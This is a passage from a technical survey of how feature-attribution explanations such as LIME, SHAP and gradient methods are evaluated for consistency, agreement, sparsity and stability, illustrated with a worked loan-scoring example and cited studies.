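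Visani and colleagues tested the indices on a credit-risk model trained on loan records from several Italian financial institutions. They ran LIME ten times on one customer, keeping seven of the 20 features. The runs agreed closely when the settings for the neighbourhood and the regression were suitable, but with poor settings each run gave different reasons why the model had rated the customer a good payer. The ten runs and both indices took under 12 seconds on a laptop, so computing time is little reason to skip the check.

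But the coefficient index is lenient. Suppose two Shapley estimates from 9 orders put the salary proof at 0.20 and 0.40, with 95% intervals of about 0 to 0.40 and 0.20 to 0.60. Because the intervals overlap, its rule would count the runs as agreeing, even though one estimate is twice the other. If the intervals are correct, about 99% of pairs will overlap however few samples each run uses, because smaller samples produce wider intervals. A high score is therefore weak evidence of consistency unless the intervals are also narrow, though a low score is still a warning.

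### Why consistency does not prove accuracy

Explanation B gets a perfect score on every consistency test, although it leaves 0.60 of the 0.85 unexplained. A version of A that samples 9 orders would do worse on these tests, but its attributions add up to 0.85 in every run. Sampling errors affect only how it splits the credit between the two proofs.

Visani and colleagues express the same reservation about their indices, since repeated runs of LIME may agree with one another and still not describe the model well. A follow-up, *OptiLIME* (2020), therefore pairs the indices with R², which measures how well LIME's linear formula fits the model's outputs near the case being explained. The method selects the most consistent setting that still fits adequately.

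Dai and colleagues compared groups of people on consistency as well as stability and found a significant difference in only one of the 36 combinations, no more than chance would produce. That combination involved LIME on a logistic regression, where inconsistency was very low for both groups.

### Agreement between methods

Data scientists often run several attribution methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

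The interviews also showed what practitioners count as disagreement. Nearly all of them (24) said that the raw numbers from different methods are not comparable, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. They looked instead at which features came out on top, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these into measures, ranking features by the absolute size of their attributions:

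feature agreement = (features on both top-k lists) / k

rank agreement = (features on both lists in the same position) / k

sign agreement = (features on both lists with the same sign) / k

A stricter version requires both the same position and the same sign. Rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order can be computed for any set of features the user cares about.

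The table compares A with B, using the order of the features in the loan formula to break ties.

| Features on each list | Feature agreement | Rank agreement | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

Feature agreement rises to 1 in the last row only because both lists contain every feature. The rank correlation over all four features is −0.78, a severe disagreement between two correct calculations on the same model.

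Krishna and colleagues then measured how often this happens with six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, and gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. They increased the number of samples until the attributions stopped changing much, so little of what they found is due to random variation.

On COMPAS, the dataset on criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple cases when explaining a neural network. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored patches of the image, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

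Some of these scores should be compared with chance. If two methods ranked d features at random, their top k features would have an average feature agreement of k/d and an average rank agreement of 1/d. Krishna and colleagues used the top five of the seven features in the COMPAS data, so random rankings would average a feature agreement of 0.71. Chance rank agreement is 0.14 on COMPAS but only 0.05 on their German credit data, which have 20 features. The larger number of features therefore partly explains why methods disagree more on the credit data, and Krishna and colleagues suggest a similar reason.

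The gradient methods also fell into two groups. Plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed with gradient times input, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. This is expected, because the first two methods measure how fast the output changes, while the other two multiply that rate by a distance. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only if the methods share the same baseline, the same way of altering inputs and the same rule for scoring the model when some features are missing, because otherwise they compute different quantities. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.

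In practice, people seem to settle disagreements less carefully. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS cases and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements involving it and gradient times input in 7%. Common reasons were the method's theory or publication date, a match with intuition, and a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. The appeal to intuition is worrying because an accurate explanation of a bad model should look wrong.

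In the study's headline result, 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no idea how to resolve disagreements. That figure appears to come from only 14 people, the participants who said they encountered such disagreements at work. Half had personal rules of thumb, 36% had no clear method, and 14% (two people) suggested using something like a fidelity metric. The result is suggestive, but the group is too small to support a precise percentage.

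*XALIGN* (2026), which compares SHAP and LIME visually, treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a reason to look more closely. The advice about disagreement is safer than the advice about agreement. Two of the paper's three methods, TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP, both calculate Shapley values, so agreement between them is mainly a check on sampling error. Different methods can also miss the same thing. For example, with a narrow enough neighbourhood, LIME gives the same result as B, that neither proof matters.

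*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) changes the model instead, training it so that different explainers agree more, and a setting controls how much more. The model could achieve this by relying less on interactions between features, since A and B coincide when the features' effects add up. That could be an improvement if accuracy holds up, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

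### The same data in a different form

Differences in data preparation can also make explanations disagree. Suppose the bank merges its two document columns into one, "has proof of means". Every applicant gets the same score as before. The Shapley values are now 0.60 for proof of means, 0.20 for the clean record and 0.05 for the account, and single-feature removal gives the same numbers. The disagreement between A and B disappears because it came entirely from the two interchangeable columns.

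Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, studied choices about how to represent features, using two datasets of American survey records. They kept the model fixed and grouped ages into 12 equal ranges, replacing each person's age with the median of its range. For one person, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth. In some other cases, its rank moved by as much as 20 places. Merging racial categories could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero.

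A company could make age look unimportant in an explanation by grouping ages into ranges. An age of 30 may get a large attribution because it is unusual among a lender's customers, while "under 50" gets a small one because it is typical. Hwang and colleagues built an automated search for age ranges that have this effect while changing few predictions. Grouping ages is routine, so an auditor who sees only the finished explanation may have no reason to be suspicious.

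Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, added a control for random variation. Patel trained a random forest to predict income, froze it, and grouped age into 3, 5 or 10 ranges, replacing each age with the midpoint of its range. The study then compared the resulting change in age's attribution with the change from rerunning the explainer. Grouping had the larger effect in all six set-ups for Kernel SHAP, by a factor of 2.4 to 59, but in only two for LIME. LIME was also 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs, which makes a real change harder to detect, so this result doesn't make it the safer choice.

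Grouping hardly changed the order of the features in Patel's study. The typical rank correlation before and after grouping was above 0.979, and the top three features typically stayed the same. The large falls that Hwang and colleagues report are therefore possible but may not be typical, though Patel tested only 120 people and one model.

Patel also proves that using Kernel SHAP to explain a frozen model with an age-grouping step in front of it is exactly equivalent to explaining the original model for a person with a different age, against background cases whose ages have also changed. With three equal ranges, for instance, the model receives an age of 29.2 for everyone under 41.3. Some of the change in attribution in both studies may therefore be a correct response to a changed input. But a reader who sees "age" in the explanation will not know which version of age it describes.

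### Models that predict equally well

Suppose that in the bank's records, every applicant with a salary proof also has a savings proof, and nobody has only one of them. The data then cannot show whether both documents matter. A second model could ignore savings altogether:

s = 0.10 + 0.60 × salary proof + 0.20 × clean record + 0.05 × long-held account

The second model gives every past applicant the same score as the original model. Its Shapley values for our applicant are (0.60, 0, 0.20, 0.05), while the original model's are (0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05). Each explanation can be right about its own model. The difference would matter to a new applicant with a savings proof, a clean record and a long-held account but no salary proof. The original model gives this person 0.95, and the second gives 0.35.

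A Rashomon set is a collection of models with nearly equal performance. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines it as all the models of a given kind whose training error is below a chosen threshold. Finding the whole set is usually impractical, so an evaluator trains a sample of models, keeps those that perform about equally well, and selects inputs on which their predictions match. The evaluator then explains those predictions with the same method and baseline for every model and compares the explanations, for example by rank correlation. Rerunning the explainer on each model shows how much of the disagreement is sampling error.

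Model Class Reliance, which *Position* (2024) describes, reports a feature's importance as a range across the good models. In the loan example, a model could split the 0.60 between the two proofs in any proportion and still fit the records perfectly. If neither weight can be negative, the salary proof's attribution could be anything from 0 to 0.60.

Experiments show that such differences are common. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), the same feature ranked anywhere from first to eleventh out of 20 across ten models with nearly identical accuracy. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), a larger study, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets. When all five models predicted the same label, 35.4% of pairwise comparisons of their SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was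 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model drives the disagreement. The pattern is clear, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The models had to agree only on the label, so one model's predicted probability might have been barely over the threshold and another's close to 1. The logistic regression was also about three percentage points less accurate on average than the tree-based models. The study used exact SHAP calculations for the trees but a sampled version for the logistic regression. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for every model on five of the datasets, the gap shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. The paper attributes this to LIME's linear approximations, but the difference in SHAP calculations may also have contributed to the original gap.

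Retraining the same type of model can also change its explanations. Thackshanaramana reports perfect agreement between copies of XGBoost, a tree-based model, trained with different seeds. But XGBoost's default settings involve no random subsampling, so the copies were probably identical and their agreement is weak evidence of consistency. For neural networks, which start from random weights, the average correlation was only 0.55, and 34.4% of comparisons were below 0.5. Thackshanaramana also cites Watson and colleagues, who found in 2022 that SHAP and integrated gradients explanations varied considerably when they retrained a network with new seeds.

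### When disagreement is a fault

If repeated runs give different explanations, that is always a fault, because neither the model nor the input has changed. Differences between the explanations of different models may be informative, and *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes that explanations should reveal how models differ and be the same only when the models work in the same way.

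By this standard, a method is also at fault if it gives the same explanation for models that behave differently. Shapley values are the same for the original loan model and the additive one that gives 0.30 for each proof. Single-feature removal distinguishes both from the model that uses only the salary proof, giving the two proofs (0, 0) in the original model, (0.30, 0.30) in the additive one and (0.60, 0) in the salary-only one. Removal explains poorly what earned the score, but it is better than Shapley values at telling these models apart.

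How much disagreement between models matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Thackshanaramana suggests averaging the rank correlations between several models' explanations of a case, and not treating any single explanation as definitive if the average is below 0.5. This is good advice for a researcher studying what predicts repayment, because the data support several answers. It is less convincing for a rejected applicant. If the bank used the model that counts only the salary proof, the missing salary proof is the reason for the rejection, whatever other models the bank might have trained. The applicant could still use the disagreement to challenge the bank's choice of model, since an equally accurate one would have approved the loan.

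## Measuring sparsity: how much does the explanation ask a person to read?

Sparsity is the easiest of the four properties to compute, because most sparsity measures use only the list of attributions. An evaluator doesn't have to run the model again, alter inputs or choose a baseline. For the same reason, an evaluator can't use most of these measures to tell a true explanation from a false one.

### Four measures of an attribution list

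The simplest measure counts the features whose attribution is above a threshold, which Dai and colleagues set at 0.01. Explanation A has four such features and B has two.

A count gives the same weight to an attribution of 0.30 as to one of 0.05. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* instead measures how evenly the total is spread, using entropy:

share of feature i = |φᵢ| / sum of all |φ|

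entropy = − sum over features of share × ln(share)

Entropy is 0 if one feature has the whole total, and ln d if d features have equal shares. A's shares are 0.35, 0.35, 0.24 and 0.06, which give an entropy of 1.24 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), close to the maximum of 1.39 for four features. B's shares of 0.80 and 0.20 give 0.50. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally important features, which is easier to interpret. This is about 3.5 for A and 1.6 for B.

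The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, also describes concentration. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, apply it to explanations of language models. With a for the absolute size of an attribution, it is:

Gini = (sum of |aᵢ − aⱼ| over all pairs of features) / (d × sum of all a)

A's six pairwise differences add up to 0.85, so its Gini index is 0.85 / (4 × 0.85) = 0.25. B's is 0.65 / (4 × 0.25) = 0.65. A higher value means a sparser explanation, and the maximum with four features is 0.75.

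Delbianco and Tohmé also count how many features, starting with the largest, it takes to reach 80% of the total. A's two proofs reach 71%, so A needs a third feature. B's clean record reaches exactly 80% by itself, so B needs only one.

| Measure | Sparser when | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features above 0.01 | Lower | 4 | 2 |
| Entropy (nats) | Lower | 1.24 | 0.50 |
| Gini index | Higher | 0.25 | 0.65 |
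| Features for 80% of the total | Lower | 3 | 1 |

B is sparser on every measure, although it omits the main reason for the score. The measures don't use the model's output, so they don't penalize B for leaving out the proofs. An explanation that assigned all 0.85 to the long-held account would score as even sparser.

It is also unclear how well these numbers match what people find complex. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* applies entropy to shortened lists too, on the grounds that their scores should be distinct. By that standard, A's top two features get the worst possible result because both score 0.30, yet "both proofs count equally" is easy to understand. Subhash and colleagues call entropy computationally convenient but doubt that it always matches people's idea of complexity.

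Entropy can also be a poor guide for combining explanations. Averaging A and B gives (0.15, 0.15, 0.20, 0.05), which has an entropy of 1.29, higher than either. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* notes this problem with averages and proposes two ways to find a combination with lower entropy. One repeatedly takes the lowest-entropy point on the line between two explanations. For A and B, that point is B itself, so the procedure would discard the proofs.

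### Effective complexity

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, propose a measure that does run the model. Effective complexity is the smallest number of top-ranked features that keep the prediction within a chosen tolerance while the other features vary:

effective complexity = smallest k for which the expected error is below ε, with the top k features fixed and the rest drawn at random

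This is the reverse of the prediction gap, which fixes k and measures the error. In the loan model, suppose we switch off each feature outside the top k half the time.

| Features held fixed | Expected error, A | Expected error, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.14, A's effective complexity is 1 and B's is 3, so A is now the sparser explanation. With a tolerance of 0.10, both have an effective complexity of 3. With 0.01, A needs all four features and B still needs three. B's two non-zero features alone leave the expected error at 0.15 or more, so meeting any of these tolerances requires adding a feature with zero attribution.

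Effective complexity measures fidelity as well as length. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested it on a known formula in which two of the six inputs have no effect. Random attributions needed all six inputs, while three gradient-based methods needed three or four.

They also used it on a network that sorts news by topic. For one excerpt, plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients each gave 25 words a non-zero attribution, so a simple count could not distinguish the methods. Their effective complexities were 17, 13 and 6. When they kept those words and replaced the rest with random ones, the predicted topic stayed the same in 77%, 75% and 76% of the altered texts, so integrated gradients did about as well with six words as plain gradients did with 17. This is only one excerpt, and the predicted topic still changed about a quarter of the time with each method.

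Averages of effective complexity can be misleading. On heart disease data with 13 features, Corrales and colleagues report averages of 3.5 for Anchor, a method that explains a prediction with an if-then rule, 4.2 for LIME and 8.6 for SHAP, with standard deviations of 4.7, 5.2 and 5.6. If the number of features lies between 1 and 13, as the definition requires, an average of 3.5 allows a standard deviation of at most about 4.9. Anchor's standard deviation is so close to this limit that most cases must have needed either about one feature or nearly all 13, and few can have needed the three or four that Corrales and colleagues describe as typical.

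They also describe the measure as the number of features needed to alter the prediction, which is a different quantity. With the earlier approval threshold of 0.50, A's top feature alone is enough to keep the approval, but the applicant loses the approval only if A's top two features are both removed.

### Thresholds, signs and scale

With a fixed threshold, the count depends on the units of the model's output. If the bank divided all its scores by 10, the account's attribution would be 0.005 and A's count would fall from 4 to 3. If it divided them by 100, the count would be 0.

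Saifullah and colleagues apply their threshold to normalised attributions, which solves the problem of units, but each feature's share of the total shrinks as inputs get longer. If 200 words have equal attributions, each has a share of 0.005, so a threshold of 0.01 would give the least sparse explanation possible a count of 0. A threshold relative to the largest attribution, such as one tenth of it, avoids both problems.

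Negative values can cause a larger error, because the formula that Dai and colleagues print counts features with φᵢ > t without taking absolute values. For an applicant who has none of the four features, explained against a baseline applicant who has them all, the Shapley values are −0.30, −0.30, −0.20 and −0.05. The formula gives 0, although this explanation is as long as A.

This could affect comparisons between groups of people, which were the purpose of that study. If the experiments used the formula as printed, a group with more refusals could have more negative attributions, which would make its explanations seem sparser. Dai and colleagues found a significant difference in sparsity in 11 of their 36 combinations, far more than chance would produce, and most often with integrated gradients. Even a real difference is not necessarily a fault. Dai and colleagues point out that the model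 may use more features for one group, and that making the explanations equally sparse could then reduce their fidelity.

That defence is weaker when the inputs are nearly identical. Dhaini and colleagues mostly used pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words, such as "she" and "he". All six attribution methods they tested could produce significant differences between the male and female sentences on the threshold count and the Gini index.

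Some sparsity measures also depend on how many features are available. Suppose the loan form had six more questions that the model ignored. A would still have four non-zero attributions, the same entropy and the same number of features making up 80% of the total. But its Gini index would rise from 0.25 to 0.70, above B's original 0.65, because the six added zeros make the attributions more concentrated by that measure. Dividing entropy by its maximum has a similar effect, lowering A's value from 0.90 to 0.54. Saifullah and colleagues normalise entropy this way to compare documents with different numbers of features. That is reasonable for comparing concentration, but a person who skips the zeros still has the same four lines to read.

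Squaring also makes attributions look more concentrated. On the phone-price model, all three methods that Delbianco and Tohmé compared needed three features to reach 80%, but their Gini indices were 0.53 for LIME, 0.56 for SHAP and 0.62 for a method that divides the variance of the predictions among the features. Variance is a squared quantity, which probably explains part of the third method's higher index. Squaring A's attributions would raise its Gini index from 0.25 to 0.35 without changing the order of the features.

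### Short lists and sparse explanations

An interface can shorten any explanation by showing only the top few rows. If it shows two rows, A lists the two proofs and B lists the record and the account, so they look equally sparse. But the hidden features receive no credit in B and 0.25 in A, which is 29% of A's total.

Showing only the top few features can leave out more of the explanation when the full list is longer. For the retail-order model, the five largest of the 15 SHAP attributions that Delbianco and Tohmé report make up only 51% of the total. A chart with five bars would leave out nearly half the attribution, and a reader could not tell this from the bars. A last row for "all other features" would solve the problem if it summed absolute values. Otherwise, large positive and negative attributions could cancel out and make the omitted part look negligible.

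LIME usually selects its features before fitting, so its coefficients form a complete short formula rather than the top of a longer list. But the user chooses how many features LIME returns, so comparing that number with SHAP's doesn't show which method is naturally sparser. An evaluator can instead give every method the same limit and compare fidelity, or measure sparsity before cutting any features.

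### What counts as one item

All these measures count each feature as the same amount of reading, which is reasonable only within one kind of data. Ten loan features take ten lines to read. Ten scattered pixels tell a viewer almost nothing, while several thousand that trace the outline of a bird can be clear at a glance. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez argue that one metric can hardly cover both LIME, which scores patches of an image, and methods that score single pixels, even when they explain the same photograph.

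The choice of units also affects measured sparsity in tables. Merging the two proof columns cuts A's count from 4 to 3 and its entropy from 1.24 to 0.75, even though no applicant's score changes.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez therefore evaluate the units separately from the attribution method. They use mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Good units should discard detail about the original input but keep what is relevant to the model's output. In one experiment, a decision tree used ten handwriting measurements to identify which of 12 copyists had written a passage of the twelfth-century Avila Bible. Replacing exact measurements with ranges cut mutual information with the original features from 8.80 to 0.92, but with the tree's predictions only from 0.49 to 0.41.

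Units can pass this test by keeping enough information on average and still spoil a particular explanation. As a control, the researchers overwrote three randomly chosen features with a meaningless value. The mutual information with the predictions was 0.51, no worse than for the original features. Yet for the passage they examined, LIME then listed some evidence for the prediction as evidence against it, or the reverse.

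### Rules, counterfactuals and prose

The condition is the natural unit for if-then rules. Subhash and colleagues list several counts from earlier work, including the number of rules, the number of conditions in the widest rule, the total number of conditions and how often terms repeat.

These counts can rank two explanations of the same decisions differently. "Approve if there is a salary proof; approve if there is a savings proof; otherwise refuse" has two rules with one condition each. "Refuse if there is neither a salary proof nor a savings proof; otherwise approve" has one rule with two conditions. The refusal version is therefore sparser by number of rules but less sparse by the width of its widest rule. Both versions state the either/or rule in two conditions, though they describe only the bank's decision, not the score.

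Subhash and colleagues also mention "cognitive chunks", the distinct concepts an explanation uses. Defining "proof of means" as either document would reduce the loan rule to one condition, but the reader would first have to learn the new term.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would change the decision, so its length is usually measured by the number of features changed. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) frames the problem as the yes-or-no question of whether changing some set of at most d features is enough to change the prediction. For an applicant with a clean record and a long-held account but no proofs, the answer is yes at d = 1, because either proof raises the score from 0.35 to 0.95. For the original applicant, the smallest such set is the two proofs. Checking every set is easy with four features, which have 15 sets, but 20 features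 have more than a million.

The number of changes is a poor measure of how hard they are to make. Doubling an income is harder than correcting two typing errors, but it counts as only one change. Subhash and colleagues describe a measure by Hsieh and colleagues that instead finds the smallest total change to the top-ranked features that would alter the classification.

For explanations in prose, an evaluator can count words or tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model processes). Corrales and colleagues had a language model turn the output of Anchor, LIME and SHAP into text for different audiences. On the heart disease data, LIME used the most tokens for machine-learning engineers (1,347, against 1,131 for Anchor) but the fewest for non-technical users (2,029, against 2,314 for Anchor). These totals include the language model's input as well as its output, so they are a better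 measure of computation than of reading time, although Corrales and colleagues present them as what a reader must process.

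## Where the metrics pull against each other

An explanation that gives every feature an attribution of 0 is perfectly sparse, stable and consistent, but useless. The metrics conflict only when an explanation also has to match the model. Consistency is the easiest to combine with fidelity, because drawing more samples usually brings repeated runs closer both to each other and to the exact answer. Sparsity and stability are harder to combine with fidelity, and with each other when fidelity is required.

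### Fidelity and sparsity

Suppose an explanation of the original applicant's score names the salary proof alone and then adds one feature at a time.

| Features named | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Salary proof | 0.25 | 0 |
| + clean record | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| + long-held account | 0 | 0.25 |
| + savings proof | 0 | 0.85 |

Three features reproduce the full score of 0.95, so an evaluator who measured only sufficiency would add no more. But a reader of that list cannot tell that proof of savings would work as well as proof of salary. Adding proof of savings to the list leaves sufficiency unchanged and raises comprehensiveness by 0.60.

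The same conflict arises wherever features can replace one another. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) gives a precise version for networks that process graphs. Call a set of features minimal if it is enough to guarantee the prediction and no smaller part of it is. An explanation gets the best possible sufficiency score exactly when it contains at least one minimal set. It gets a necessity score above zero only when it overlaps every minimal set. (Necessity, like comprehensiveness, measures how much the prediction changes when the named part changes.)

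The same reasoning applies to the bank's decision to approve scores of at least 0.50. Either the salary proof or the savings proof alone guarantees approval, so there are two minimal sets. An explanation that names only the salary proof has perfect sufficiency because it contains one set, but no necessity because it misses the other. The paper's overall fidelity score is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, so this explanation would get 0. The shortest explanation that avoids a 0 names both proofs. If the bank accepted any one of ten documents, the explanation would have to name all ten, because a list of features cannot express "or".

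A shorter explanation doesn't always have lower fidelity. In the news example from Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, integrated gradients preserved the prediction about as well with six words as plain gradients did with 17. Shortening an explanation has to reduce fidelity only when it contains no unnecessary features.

### Sparsity and stability

The original applicant has more than one shortest sufficient list, because the proof of savings could replace the proof of salary. If the software breaks the tie at random, two runs can produce different lists.

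Graded proofs break the tie but make the list unstable. For the applicant with a salary proof of 0.90 and a savings proof of 0.89, the shortest list that reproduces the score exactly is the salary proof, the clean record and the account. If the savings proof rises to 0.91, it replaces the salary proof on the list, although the score rises by only 0.006. Because the larger proof gets all the credit, the attributions move by 1.086 in L1 distance, as they did for integrated gradients. The Shapley values use one more feature but move by only 0.012, so leaving out that feature makes the explanation about 90 times less stable.

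An evaluator could accept any list within 0.01 of the full score and prefer the document that comes first on the form. The salary proof then stays on the list for both applicants, which lowers sufficiency by at most 0.006. But the switch still happens once the shortfall exceeds 0.01. If the savings proof rises to 0.92, the list with the salary proof falls 0.012 short, and the savings proof replaces it.

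Merging the documents into one item, "best proof of means", works better. The merged item's contribution goes from 0.54 to 0.546, so the explanation is short, accurate and stable. But it no longer shows which document counted, and that may or may not matter to the applicant.

### Fidelity and stability

The gradient for the applicant with proofs of 0.90 and 0.89 is (0.60, 0, 0.20, 0.05), and its first two values swap when the savings proof rises above 0.90. Averaging the gradients from both sides of that threshold gives (0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05), which stays the same when the applicant crosses the threshold. SmoothGrad approaches this average as its noise increases. It assigns the two proofs values of 0.46 and 0.14 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and 0.32 and 0.28 when the standard deviation is 0.1.

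The averaged gradient is the steadier explanation, but it is wrong about small changes. If the salary proof rises by 0.005, the score rises by 0.003, and the averaged gradient predicts a rise of only 0.0015. It predicts the same rise when the savings proof improves by 0.005, though the score then doesn't change.

The order reverses for large changes. The table shows the typical error (the square root of infidelity) when one of the two proofs moves up or down by a given amount.

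| Size of the change | Error of the gradient | Error of the averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.0015 |
| 0.10 | 0.038 | 0.027 |

If the salary proof falls by 0.10, the score then depends on the savings proof and drops by only 0.006. The gradient predicts a drop of 0.06, and the averaged gradient predicts 0.03. The averaged gradient has the smaller error for any fall larger than 0.02, which is twice the gap between the two proofs.

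Two results on the relationship between stability and faithfulness seem to contradict each other. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue that an explanation method may become less faithful as it becomes more stable, and prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad. Yeh and colleagues show that the right amount of smoothing can improve both stability and faithfulness.

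Much of the difference comes from how fidelity is defined. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* that Tan and Tian's fidelity measure is equivalent to closeness to the gradient if the perturbation is Gaussian and the distance Euclidean. By that measure the plain gradient has perfect fidelity, and smoothing lowers fidelity wherever it changes the gradient. In the loan example, smoothing lowers it by 0.30² + 0.30² = 0.18, measured as squared distance from the gradient.

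Yeh and colleagues use infidelity, which depends on how the evaluator chooses to change the input. In their test of plain gradients on handwritten digits, they replaced each image with a noisy blank one. Smoothing cut maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. They report that smoothing improved both measures for every method and dataset, but their results include two ties. The gradient's sensitivity stayed at 1.15 on one set of colour photographs, and guided backpropagation's infidelity stayed at 0.15 on another.

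According to their theorem, it helps if the model's response to the chosen changes varies little between neighbouring inputs, compared with the errors of the explanations there. It also helps if those errors point in different directions, so that averaging cancels them. The loan switch meets this second condition for large changes, because one gradient leaves out the savings proof and the other leaves out the salary proof.

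They also construct a function of two inputs, a and b, whose gradient keeps switching between (1, 0) and (0, 1) as b changes. At a = 20 and b = 11.9 the gradient is (1, 0), which gives b zero weight, yet raising b to 15.9 raises the output from 16 to 18. The average gradient, (0.5, 0.5), predicts that rise exactly but would be wrong about any very small step.

As they widened the smoothing on the digits from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity by their measure fell at first and then gradually rose. So smoothing can improve both properties up to a point, after which an evaluator has to choose between lower sensitivity and lower infidelity. An evaluator who insists that explanations match the gradient may have to choose from the start.

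Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, find a similar trade-off, but they use stability to mean how little a heatmap changes when the network's training data change. They prove an upper limit on the effect of replacing one training example, and this limit falls as SmoothGrad's noise widens. They also prove an upper limit on the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed heatmaps, and this one rises in proportion to the noise. The actual distance doesn't have to rise with its limit. If the model is linear, for example, its gradient is the same everywhere and smoothing changes nothing.

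Evaluators can also remove the conflict by changing the fidelity test. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) reports that its smoothing method slightly lowered the scores of some explanations on the usual fidelity metrics but significantly raised them on "robust" versions of those metrics, introduced in the same paper. The second result is relevant to a reader who cares about a whole neighbourhood of inputs, but it is weak evidence that the smoothed explanations describe the original input better.

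*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robustness should help researchers find faithful explanations, though it grants that this may depend on the fidelity criterion. The claim does not hold in general, because an explanation that never changes is perfectly robust but can be unfaithful. A narrower claim, that extreme instability is a warning sign of low fidelity, has better support. Yeh and colleagues prove that if an explanation is much more sensitive than the model, its infidelity must be large for some nearby input.

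Smoothing also makes the explanation in this example less sparse. The averaged gradient has four non-zero attributions, up from three in the original, and its entropy rises from 0.75 to 1.24. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes smoothing as a way to make explanations less complex by giving up some fidelity, where "complexity" means how grainy a heatmap looks. A smooth heatmap can be less complex in that sense while spreading credit over more pixels.

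Choosing a different model can avoid some of these trade-offs. Tan and Tian prove that the stability of an explanation depends on the stability of the model, so a robust model gets stable explanations without any extra step to stabilize them. Yeh and colleagues trained a digit classifier to withstand deliberately misleading inputs and found that the gradient's sensitivity fell from 2.32 to 0.21 and its infidelity from 2.42 to 0.36. Some of the drop in infidelity may only mean that the new network's output changes less, since infidelity is measured in squared units of the output.

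### Choosing the balance

Tadesse and colleagues state that fidelity, stability and two other properties can reach their best values together only if the model is linear. They measure the loss of fidelity as the squared distance between the explanation and the gradient, and the loss of stability as the squared difference between explanations of different inputs. The fidelity loss is 0 everywhere only if the explanation always equals the gradient, and the stability loss is 0 only if the explanation is the same for every input. Both can therefore be 0 only if the gradient is the same for every input, which means the model is linear.

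A linear model isn't enough to satisfy all four properties. The third, smoothness, requires similar features, such as neighbouring pixels, to get similar attributions. The fourth is low complexity, measured as the sum of the absolute attributions. A loan model that added 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.05 for its four features would have no loss of fidelity or stability, but its complexity would be 0.85. Only a model that ignored its inputs could have zero loss on all four.

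The result also depends on defining fidelity as closeness to the gradient. Tadesse and colleagues consider another definition, in which the attributions times the feature values should reproduce the model's output, measured from the baseline score of 0.10. Under this definition, the single explanation (0.303, 0.30, 0.20, 0.05) reproduces the scores of both applicants, who are on opposite sides of the switch. It has perfect stability and fidelity for this pair, although the model is not linear. It does not reproduce the score of an applicant with only one proof.

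Since most models are not linear, the researchers let the user set the balance. Their method, POE (Property Optimized Explanations), chooses the attributions that minimise a weighted sum of losses:

total loss = λ₁ × loss of fidelity + λ₂ × loss of stability + λ₃ × complexity + …

For the two loan applicants, with weight on fidelity and stability only, the method gives these attributions for the salary and savings proofs.

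| Weight on fidelity | Weight on stability | Savings at 0.89 | Savings at 0.91 | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60, 0 | 0, 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.45, 0.15 | 0.15, 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.36, 0.24 | 0.24, 0.36 | 0.24 |

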